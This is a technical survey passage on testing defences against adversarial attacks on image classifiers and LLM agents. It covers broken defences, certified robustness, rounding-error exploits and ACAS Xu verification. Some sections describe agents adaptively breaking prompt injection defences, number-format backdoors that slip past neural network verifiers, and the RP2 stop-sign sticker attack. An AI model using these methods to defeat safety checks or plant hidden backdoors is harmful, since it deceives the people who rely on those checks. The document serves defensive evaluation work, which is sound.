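Many of the original tests used a fixed set of attacks that others had built against other models. A defence can beat such a set by exploiting features peculiar to those attacks. One of the ten detectors from 2017 relied on a statistical difference between natural and doctored pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the picture, which is nearly always black in that dataset and which the usual attacks happened to alter slightly. The difference disappeared on colour photographs. The same problem returned with language models, where researchers commonly tested a defence on a published list of old jailbreaks.

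Other tests did search for new adversarial examples, but not for long enough. The original test of ensemble diversity stopped most of its searches after ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues let the same kind of search take larger steps and run until it stopped improving, accuracy fell from 48 to 10 per cent. Repeating the search brought accuracy down to 7 per cent, and a different kind of search took it to zero. The original paper listed many attacks, but several were so alike that if one failed, the others probably would too.

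A white-box attacker usually computes the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. If the defence contains a rounding step, random noise or a very long chain of computation, the gradient may be zero, erratic or useless. The attacker's search then fails, although the model misclassifies just as many nearby images as it did without the defence. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 worked in this way, and k-Winners Take All did so by design.

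A defence can also spoil its gradients by accident. The code for the error-correcting defence did so through a numerically unstable calculation. The original paper reported nearly 40 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, half the full range. This result should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with that allowance can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can then do better than chance among the ten classes. The paper nevertheless cited the results as evidence that the defence's gradients were sound.

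Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, an attack allowed to change the input without limit sometimes fails, or random search finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a test was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case. The signs are good defeaters for a test result, but ruling them out removes only some of the doubt about it.

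### Why adversarial training lasted

Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, until it gets them right. In the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2018, the developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (*x*, *y*), of [ max over δ of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, ℓ is the model's error, and δ is a change to the image that alters no pixel by more than ε. The inner part is an attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the error most. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the resulting error. Because the model changes throughout training, the developer has to repeat the attack at every stage and can't prepare the altered images in advance.

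This was the defence that kept 47 per cent accuracy in 2018. It probably lasted because it does not depend on making the attacker's search fail. Training requires useful gradients, because without them the developer's own attack would find nothing for the model to learn from. Outside testers can then use those gradients too. Its developers had also tested it with strong attacks and claimed no more than the tests supported.

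Adding another defence to adversarial training often made it worse. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding had 30 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with ME-Net, a defence that deletes and reconstructs pixels. Combined with adversarial training, it had 32 per cent accuracy, compared with more than 40 for adversarial training alone. In both cases the attack used in training was too weak, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks. Three of the twelve language model defences had a similar fault. Their developers trained them on attacks largely prepared in advance, and all three failed against new ones.

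With a robust accuracy of 47 per cent, a model still gets more than half of attacked inputs wrong, which is far too many for a sign reader that may miss only one sign in 500. Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *MultiRobustBench*, which *Auto-ART* (2026) summarises, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, and in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. Training a sign reader against small pixel changes therefore gives little evidence that it can resist stickers.

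### What a standard attack suite can show

After 2018, researchers needed a test that did not depend on each author's skill. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with preset settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's output scores, so hidden gradients do not stop it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same year, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers.

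A suite counts an image as correctly handled only if every attack in it fails on that image. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 40. The model's accuracy is 60 per cent against either attack alone, but only 20 per cent against an attacker who can try both. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended reporting accuracy against the best attack for each image.

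If a model classifies 55 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, its true robust accuracy on those images is at most about 55 per cent, and a better attack may lower that limit. The limit is often quite close to the true value for a plain classifier without random steps, but it may be far too high for a model with a detector or random noise around it, since a preset attack takes no account of such parts. RobustBench therefore restricts its standard ranking to models without randomness or other features known to interfere with the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences they examined.

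An attack suite is good at exposing weak defences with little effort, so a manufacturer should always run one. But surviving it supports only the claim that its attacks fail within the tested limit on pixel changes. A public suite can also become less useful as evidence over time, because designers try ideas until one scores well.

### How far a passed test should raise confidence

The measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence does not take into account how common robust components are in the first place. Bayes' rule does. The following numbers are illustrative. Let 10 per cent of published defences be robust, and let all robust ones pass every test. If a share *w* of the weak ones also passes, then

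P(robust | passed) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × *w*).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defences are robust, and that 90 per cent of the weak ones pass the test their own authors run. Then 100 robust and 810 weak defences pass, so passing raises confidence that a given defence is robust only from 10 to about 11 per cent. Suppose instead that an independent team runs an adaptive attack that only 15 per cent of the weak defences survive. Then 100 robust and 135 weak defences survive, and confidence rises to about 43 per cent. This is much stronger evidence, but a surviving defence is still more likely to be weak than robust.

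A second attack of the same quality by another team would raise confidence from 43 per cent to about 83 per cent, but only if the two teams' oversights are unrelated. If both teams use the same tools and read the same papers, a weak defence that survived the first attack will probably survive the second, and confidence will stay much closer to 43 per cent.

The re-evaluations are a poor source for the starting figure of 10 per cent. They broke nearly every defence they tested, but the researchers chose which ones to test. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They reported every evaluation they had planned and "did not cherry-pick" afterwards, which rules out selective reporting but doesn't make the thirteen a random sample. Nasr and colleagues also wanted a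 range of techniques. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their own literature search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, and nobody knows how many of the others would survive re-evaluation.

The 2018 study comes closest to a clean base rate because it took every paper of a certain type from one conference. Two of the nine defences held up, or 22 per cent. Surviving the independent attack would raise confidence from 22 per cent to about 66 per cent, but from 2 per cent to only 12. A single confidence figure in an assurance case would therefore mostly reflect the starting assumption. The comparison between the two kinds of test is more reliable, because the independent attack gives much stronger evidence than the authors' own under any of these assumptions.

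The example also treats "robust" as a yes-or-no property. Adversarial training at 47 per cent is robust in the sense that its published figure was about right. The assurance case for the sign reader needs to show that the attack success rate stays below what the car can tolerate, and a defence with an accurate published figure could still exceed that limit.

### What makes a failed attack count for more

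The re-evaluations suggest several things to look for in the report of an attack that failed.

Testers should be independent, because almost all of the thirteen defences from 2020 had already survived their authors' own adaptive attacks. Independent testers still need the authors' help, above all their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the authors had not released the code. EN 304 223 does not require independent testing, so a manufacturer who wants it has to arrange it separately.

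The testers should also know everything about the defence. MELON's two results differ by 19 points, which shows how much this knowledge can matter, and a manufacturer can't count on its design staying secret for the life of a car.

A test report should record what the attackers tried, including what failed. Carlini and Wagner tested one detector that relied on random changes inside the network. Their first informed attack still left it catching 60 per cent of doctored images, but a revised attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Had they stopped after the first attack, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They still consider it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they did not break completely, because on colour photographs it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though these remained invisible. A test result is more credible when further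 effort barely improves the attack. For one of the 2020 defences, doubling the length of the search and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point, which Tramèr and colleagues took as one reason to think their figure was nearly right.

A defence can look better simply because testing it takes a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues did no further experiments on Mixup inference because each attempt took so much computation, and they held back on one version of ME-Net for the same reason. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

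The attack also has to work on an undefended model. If it cannot fool the sign reader without the defence, its failure against the defended reader is not evidence that the defence works. Carlini and Wagner ran this comparison for their transfer attack, which succeeded 98 per cent of the time against the unprotected network.

The report should also state how much the defence disrupts ordinary use, since a detector that flags everything would stop every attack but also block all legitimate use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers language models that can use tools and act for a user. It finds that most published evaluations of these agents omit the false alarm rate, and that most still use a fixed attack strategy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a better example, a protocol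 for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The protocol gives the attacker the defence's rules, compares the defended agent's usefulness with that of an undefended one, and sets out in advance what either outcome would mean.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate them, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an AI agent a paper and its code and asks it to break the defence. In the March 2025 version, the best agent succeeded on 21 per cent of 51 real implementations. A later version reports 37 per cent for the best combination of agents, and 87 per cent on simplified classroom versions of defences. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three prompt injection defences, including MELON, and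 tailored attacks to them, which raised attack success by up to 50 to 60 per cent.

*Claudini* (2026) used agents to invent new attack algorithms, giving them more than 30 earlier methods and a way to test each new idea automatically. Their best algorithm, developed on unrelated models, succeeded in every trial against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier automated method. Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents without access to those methods did much worse. This fits the earlier finding that the tools for breaking defences usually exist already but have to be applied with care. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum for evaluating any defence.

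*AutoDojo* (2026) automates a weaker attacker who adapts to the defence without seeing inside the model. Across ten prompt injection defences and five models, it finds that fixed tests often overestimate protection and that many defences either are insecure or make the agent much less useful.

A break found by an agent counts as much as one found by a person, once someone has checked it on the defence as its authors meant it to run. The check is needed because Carlini and colleagues warn that their benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions of defences or poor settings. An agent's failure to break a defence counts for less. If 10 per cent of defences are robust, as assumed before, the 37 per cent figure implies that the agents missed well over half of the weak ones, and surviving them raises confidence that a defence is robust only from 10 to about 16 per cent. Those agents used 2025 models,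 and models have improved quickly since, so surviving a current agent is probably stronger evidence. People were also still ahead of automated attacks in late 2025. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants, and in a selected comparison the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

A defence that someone broke in 2018 is still broken, but surviving the tests of that time is now weaker evidence of security. A few researchers with limited time ran those tests, whereas an attacker today can set AI agents to work on a defence for days. The old test reports remain true, but an assurance case that relies on one for a claim about present attackers needs a new test.

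Published defences often cannot be run, even when their code is public. Carlini and colleagues identified 211 distinct defence papers with public code but got only 46 of them to work. Most of the failures were due to outdated software or missing instructions. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the exact model, the defence and the attack code in runnable form, so that testers can repeat the evaluation whenever a stronger attack appears.

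## A certified image classifier and what its certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. A failed attack gives no such guarantee, because a better attack may still succeed. Randomised smoothing is the usual way to certify large image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the version that later work builds on.

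### How randomised smoothing works

The method starts from any classifier *f*, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier *g* around it. To classify an image *x*, a computer makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy, runs *f* on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. In symbols,

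*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²*I*).

If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so the vote cannot change much. The proof turns this into a distance, measuring a change δ by its L2 length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

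Suppose *f* answers "stop sign" on noisy copies of *x* with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Many different base classifiers fit that description. The proof looks for the worst of them, the one whose "stop sign" vote falls fastest when the attacker shifts the image by δ. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers "stop sign" on the near side. For a share *p* of the noise to land on that side, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shifting the image towards the boundary lowers the probability of "stop sign" to

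Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

*R* is the certified radius. If the worst base classifier keeps its majority within *R*, the real one does too. The argument doesn't depend on how *f* works, so *f* can be a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from *p* alone, because for any longer δ, some base classifier with the same *p* loses its majority.

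Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a small batch of noisy copies to choose the candidate class, then a larger, fresh batch to compute a lower confidence limit for *p*. If the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 copies "stop sign", the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, *R* is about 0.64 when σ is 0.5. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

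### An ImageNet classifier built from public parts

Certifying a classifier is much harder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, than on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

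The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead uses two public models without further training. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and a classifier then labels the cleaned copy. The denoiser (552 million parameters) and the classifier (305 million) together form *f*, so the proof applies to the pair. Without smoothing, the classifier labels 88.6 per cent of unmodified images correctly.

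They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The 71.1 per cent at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the best earlier result. The zeros result from sampling. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit for *p* is only about 0.9993, which caps *R* at about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25.

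The best figures at different radii belong to different classifiers, and anyone deploying one has to choose a noise level. The classifier with the 71.1 per cent figure certifies no images at radius 1.0. The one that certifies 13.1 per cent of images at radius 3.0 misclassifies or abstains on 40 per cent of unaltered images.

Newer work mostly keeps this method and improves the denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same denoiser and classifier but cleans the image in several guided steps. Letting five cleaned versions vote raises its certified accuracy but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with the mismatch between cleaned images and the ones the classifier learned from. Its comparison tables also show how much results depend on the task. On handwritten digits, the SmoothMix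 method certifies 96.9 per cent of images at radius 0.75.

### From a certificate to a claim of security

Suppose the maker of the stop-sign reader smooths it and reports a certified accuracy of 71 per cent at radius 0.5. Arguing from this figure to "evasion is under control" takes six inferences:

1. from a label that stays the same to a label that is right;
2. from the test images to the images that cars will meet;
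3. from changes shorter than the radius to the changes attackers make;
4. from a sample of noisy copies to the true vote;
5. from exact arithmetic to the arithmetic of a computer;
6. from the classifier to everything before and after it in the car.

A wrong label can be certified as easily as a right one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an adversarial example may lie well inside the region of the wrong class and so receive a certificate. A backdoor can have the same effect. If poisoned data has trained the network to associate a yellow square with "speed limit", the smoothed network may well certify "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square on it. (Certificates against poisoning are a separate technique.) These wrong certificates don't inflate certified accuracy in testing, which counts only correct labels, but on the road there is no correct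 label to check against. The car's protection comes from the certified ball around the original, unaltered image, which the car never receives.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certifying an incoming image gives an operator reliable information only when the certificate is missing. They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, since attackers can use them to rule out places to search.

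**Future inputs.** Certified accuracy is therefore a statistic about untouched images, and it is subject to sampling error. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error on 71 per cent is about plus or minus three points, and it applies only to new photographs similar to those tested. The sample is far too small to show that the sign reader meets its target of fewer than two misses in 1,000, because a component that missed exactly two in 1,000 would still have no misses on a test of this size about one time in seven.

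An attacker can also choose which images to attack. The 29 per cent of images without a correct certificate at radius 0.5 might be those taken in low sun or with a half-hidden sign. Someone who wants the classifier to fail at a particular junction can wait for such conditions.

Certifying each image as it arrives would take the car too long. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres. The larger models of Carlini and colleagues take 1.5 seconds for a single pass. Predicting by majority vote without certifying takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but it abstains on 12 per cent of ordinary images. With 10,000 copies, that falls to 1 per cent. An attacker can also use a change slightly shorter than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and force an abstention. Abstentions would not count against the sign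 reader's original claim, which concerned misses without a signal of uncertainty, but a car that abstains at every junction an attacker has tampered with still has an availability problem.

**The size of the ball.** A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64, the certified radius, evenly over all of them, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017. This is about 0.4 of a grey level, one of the 255 steps in which cameras usually record brightness. Brightening the whole picture by one grey level is a change of length 1.5, more than twice the radius.

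A change concentrated in a few pixels can also fall outside the certificate. Raising one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum is a change of length 1, which also exceeds 0.64. A sticker that covers 2 per cent of the picture alters about 3,000 values, and if it changes each by half the full range, the length is about 27. Certifying that distance with 10,000 copies would require σ above 8, or noise more than eight times as large as the difference between black and white. No classifier could recognise anything through that much noise. The certificate therefore does not cover stickers, and certificates designed for patches use other methods.

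The ball is small even compared with the attacks researchers use in the laboratory. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 allows a change of 0.031 to every value, so the whole change can have a length of up to 1.7. Carlini and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results up to a radius of 1.0, where their best version certifies about 36 per cent of the test images. Cullen and colleagues add that slight rotations and shifts of the picture usually fall outside such balls too.

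The certificate does not cover changes outside the ball, even those that nearly every classifier would handle, such as one extra grey level of brightness. For these changes, the assurance case has to rely on attack tests or on statistical estimates of how often nearby images fail.

**The sample of noisy copies.** Each certificate in Cohen and colleagues' tests has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a radius that is too large. If a manufacturer issued a million of them, up to about 1,000 could be wrong. This is the easiest of the six doubts to deal with, because the error comes from noise that the defender draws after the attacker has chosen the image. With 10,000 copies, lowering the chance of error to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 3.2σ to 3.0σ. However, the manufacturer must use noise that an attacker cannot predict, and must not keep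 rerunning the procedure until it gives a certificate.

### Rounding errors that break a proof

The proof treats colour values as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds them after every operation. Several groups have used this difference to produce false certificates.

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example of a false certificate that fits in ten lines of code. The "image" is a single number, and the base classifier subtracts 210/255 from it, adds 210/255 back and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, noisy copies of 210/255 pass the check practically every time, but noisy copies of 0 pass only 46 per cent of the time, because rounding leaves traces of the original number. Smoothing therefore certifies the answer 1 for every input within 1.26 of 210/255,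 even though the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is about 0.8 away.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to photographs. They built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100 per cent at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could use such a classifier on a known test set and a normal network for everything else, which they compare to the diesel cars whose software recognised the emissions test. Their remedy is a version of smoothing that remains valid under rounding. The classifiers they tested that were not built to exploit rounding received nearly the same certificates with the remedy as without it, so for such classifiers the rounding problem may be mostly theoretical. There is still little reason to omit the remedy, because it runs at almost the same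 speed as standard smoothing on ordinary images.

Exact verifiers have the same weakness. They analyse a network's own calculations, with no added noise, and either prove a property or produce a counterexample. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust around particular images. They dimmed a test image until it only just passed verification, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. From there, they tried tiny random variations until the running network gave a different label. The attack needed separate images for each software implementation because each one rounds differently. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images, and recommends interval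 arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through every calculation.

When the supplier is honest, these failures happen extremely close to the edge of what the verifier approves, so a small safety margin removes most of the concern. This does not hold when the supplier is malicious. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a classifier of handwritten digits. The result is 0 with 32-bit numbers, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and 1 with 64-bit numbers. By connecting this neuron to a backdoor, they made a network that classifies 98 per cent of digits correctly in one format and 0.1 per cent in the other.

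Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed a backdoor of this sort when the verifier used a different number format from the one that triggered the backdoor. All the verifiers also missed a backdoor that depends on the order in which a long list of numbers is added. Interval arithmetic can solve this problem only if it follows the same order as the deployed network, and graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network. In an assurance case, those assumptions become context that the manufacturer has to keep true. They cover the chip, the number format, the software library and even how many images the computer processes at once. An update to any of these can invalidate the proof even if the network's parameters stay the same.

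### The rest of the processing chain

The certificate applies to the 224 by 224 values that enter the smoothing procedure. A car's camera records a much larger picture. Other software finds the part that may contain a sign, cuts it out and shrinks it, and each of these operations can enlarge an attacker's change. If the software shrinks the picture by keeping one pixel in ten in each direction, 1% of the original pixels determine everything the classifier receives. If an attacker can make the software that looks for signs miss one, the classifier never receives an image of it to label.

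A guarantee for the output does not cover the car's behavior either, because braking depends on what the planning software does with a sequence of labels. In one aircraft system, the proofs are much stronger than any available for photographs, but proving properties of a component still falls far short of showing that the whole system is safe.

### ACAS Xu, where the proofs cover whole regions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes.

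Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which are units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Once we know which units are passing their number on, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard method called simplex can check it. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex so that it can break the ReLU rule temporarily and repair it later. It splits a problem into two cases only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. In the paper's tests, the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300.

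They checked ten properties. One requires that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and they proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies. Another limits how poor a score "clear of conflict" may get when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time, and ran out of time on the other four. The program also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, a fault already suspected from simulations, which retraining was meant to correct.

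These proofs differ in kind from the certificate of an ImageNet classifier. They hold for every combination of distances, angles and speeds within a stated range, including untested ones, and they show that the advice is sensible, not merely constant. This is possible because there are only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on an angle and a speed. An ImageNet classifier takes 150,528 colour values as input, and nobody can write "contains a stop sign" as limits on those. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses rounded arithmetic and so does not strictly guarantee its results.

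### Why the proven properties did not prevent collisions

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment, but the system is meant to keep two aircraft apart for minutes. It gives new advice every second, and the drone's movements change the inputs to the next calculation. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe.

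They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every possible collision, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the system's own advice could have led there from a safe distance. A collision here means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same height.

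The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred when replayed on the original system without rounding. In one, a slow drone faces a fast intruder. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, at about 18 kilometres, but the drone is too slow to get clear. In another, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the drone is already moving out of its path when the system turns the drone back into that path.

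Random simulation would have had trouble finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 collisions. With the aircraft climbing or descending relative to each other, there were about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters. None of the simulations reached the more extreme speed combinations that the backward search found.

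The proven properties were true but did not guarantee safety. Proving that the system orders a turn does not prove that the turn is in the right direction, or early enough for this drone at this speed. Each property covers only some situations, and a collision course can pass through situations that none of them covers. The properties also concern the networks one at a time, while the system switches between networks depending on its previous advice. The safety argument would also need to show that any flight in which all ten properties hold at every second ends without a collision. Nobody had shown this, and the counterexamples suggest it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for such a completeness claim whenever an argument splits a claim into parts.

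A jump in the network's input may have caused one of the collisions. A few seconds before it, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right", just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point the input angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, though the aircraft have barely moved. This matters for image certificates too, because a network that is stable under small changes to its input can still change its output sharply after a small change in the world, if the software that prepares the input turns that small change into a large one.

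Bak and Tran proved the system safe for a restricted case, in which the drone always flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and its inputs are rounded to the grid in flight as well. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision. An assurance case could use the proof, with the speed range and the rounding as part of its context, but few drones fly that fast.

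### How large a network exact verifiers can handle

The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, are still among the test problems in the annual competition for exact verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 11 teams worked on 30 sets of problems, with 3,618 problems and 553 networks in total. The previous round had 8 teams and 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

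The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, roughly as many inputs as the ImageNet classifier above. Only 18 of the problems use it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Another 45 problems involve recognising traffic signs, with networks of 0.9 to 1.7 million parameters and images much smaller than a camera produces.

How hard a network is to verify depends as much on its type and the amount of permitted change as on its size. Vision transformers, such as Carlini and colleagues' classifier, are hard to verify. The two that the competition uses for robustness problems on CIFAR-10 have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, about one four-thousandth as many as that classifier. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the problems allow changes of just one grey level. Smoothing is still the practical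 choice for a modern full-size classifier.

The competition's rules help show how far to trust a verifier. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that none exists is harder to check. One set of problems therefore serves only to catch verifiers that wrongly report that there is no counterexample. This year the organisers also changed how they treat rounding. If a counterexample works only when they allow a small numerical error in the network's output, the team that found it still gets full points, but a team that reported a proof for the same problem loses none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because borderline cases can still come out differently on another machine.

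Two people had the AI system Claude Code write the second-place verifier, vibecheck, over two months. Verifiers may soon be easy to obtain, which makes it more important to check them. A manufacturer could require two independently written verifiers to agree, or use one that outputs a proof that a simpler program can check.

### What a narrow proof is worth

With so many gaps between the certificate and the claim, one could conclude that certificates are not worth the trouble, and Cullen and colleagues come close to doing so. They suspect that today's guarantees provide more "security theater" than security, because a manufacturer who hears that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection.

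*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that it is. It treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for a model in a security-critical role, and certification as a way out of the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a new attack. The second point is strong because, if a certificate is sound, no attack inside the ball can succeed on that image, including attacks by AI agents that do not exist yet. A manufacturer with the certificate can stop testing for those attacks and work on others.

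The measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend reflects this. Suppose the procedure certifies 70 per cent of the images that are robust within the radius and 0.1 per cent of those that are not. A certificate then scores (0.70 − 0.001)/(0.70 + 0.001), or about 0.997, far higher than any failed attack in the previous section could score. But this score applies to a claim about changes that are too small to see, and the certificate adds almost no support to a claim about stickers.

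A minimum requirement of robustness to small changes is most useful when a component fails it. If a sign classifier changes its answer when every colour value moves by less than half a grey level, there is good reason to doubt it in fog or rain too, whether or not anyone attacks it. Passing is much weaker evidence of protection against attack, because real attackers have little reason to keep their changes that small. Someone who doctors a sign has to keep other drivers from noticing, and drivers overlook far larger changes than these.

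Cullen and colleagues worry mostly about how people will read the word "certified", and careful wording in the assurance case can address much of that concern. A defensible sub-claim for the ImageNet classifier with σ at 0.25 would be that it correctly labels at least 68 per cent of photographs like those in the test set, even if an attacker changes each 224 by 224 image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The 68 per cent figure allows for the margin of error from testing on 1,000 images. The claim still assumes that the smoothing procedure is valid under rounding and that the attacker cannot choose the photographs.

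## Traffic sign attacks in the laboratory and on commercial cars

A roadside attacker has to alter the sign itself because they cannot edit the pixels in a car's camera. The alteration has to still work after printing, in changing light, and as the camera's distance and angle change from frame to frame. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that a few stickers can meet these requirements. Later studies tested their attack and its successors on a complete driving system and on commercial cars, at first with much less success.

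### The stop sign stickers

The attack, called RP2, looks for a pattern δ that solves

min over δ of λ‖*M*δ‖ + *N* + average over *x* of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *T*(*M*δ)), *t*).

The last term measures how far the classifier *f* is from giving the attacker's chosen label *t*. It is an average over photographs *x* of the sign from many distances and angles, some artificially cropped or brightened. *T* fits the pattern to the sign's position in each photograph, and *M* confines it to chosen areas. λ sets the penalty on the pattern's size, and *N* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. To choose the areas, Eykholt and colleagues first let the pattern spread over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours few changed pixels, and saw where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed graffiti-like sticker shapes there, since drivers tend to ignore graffiti.

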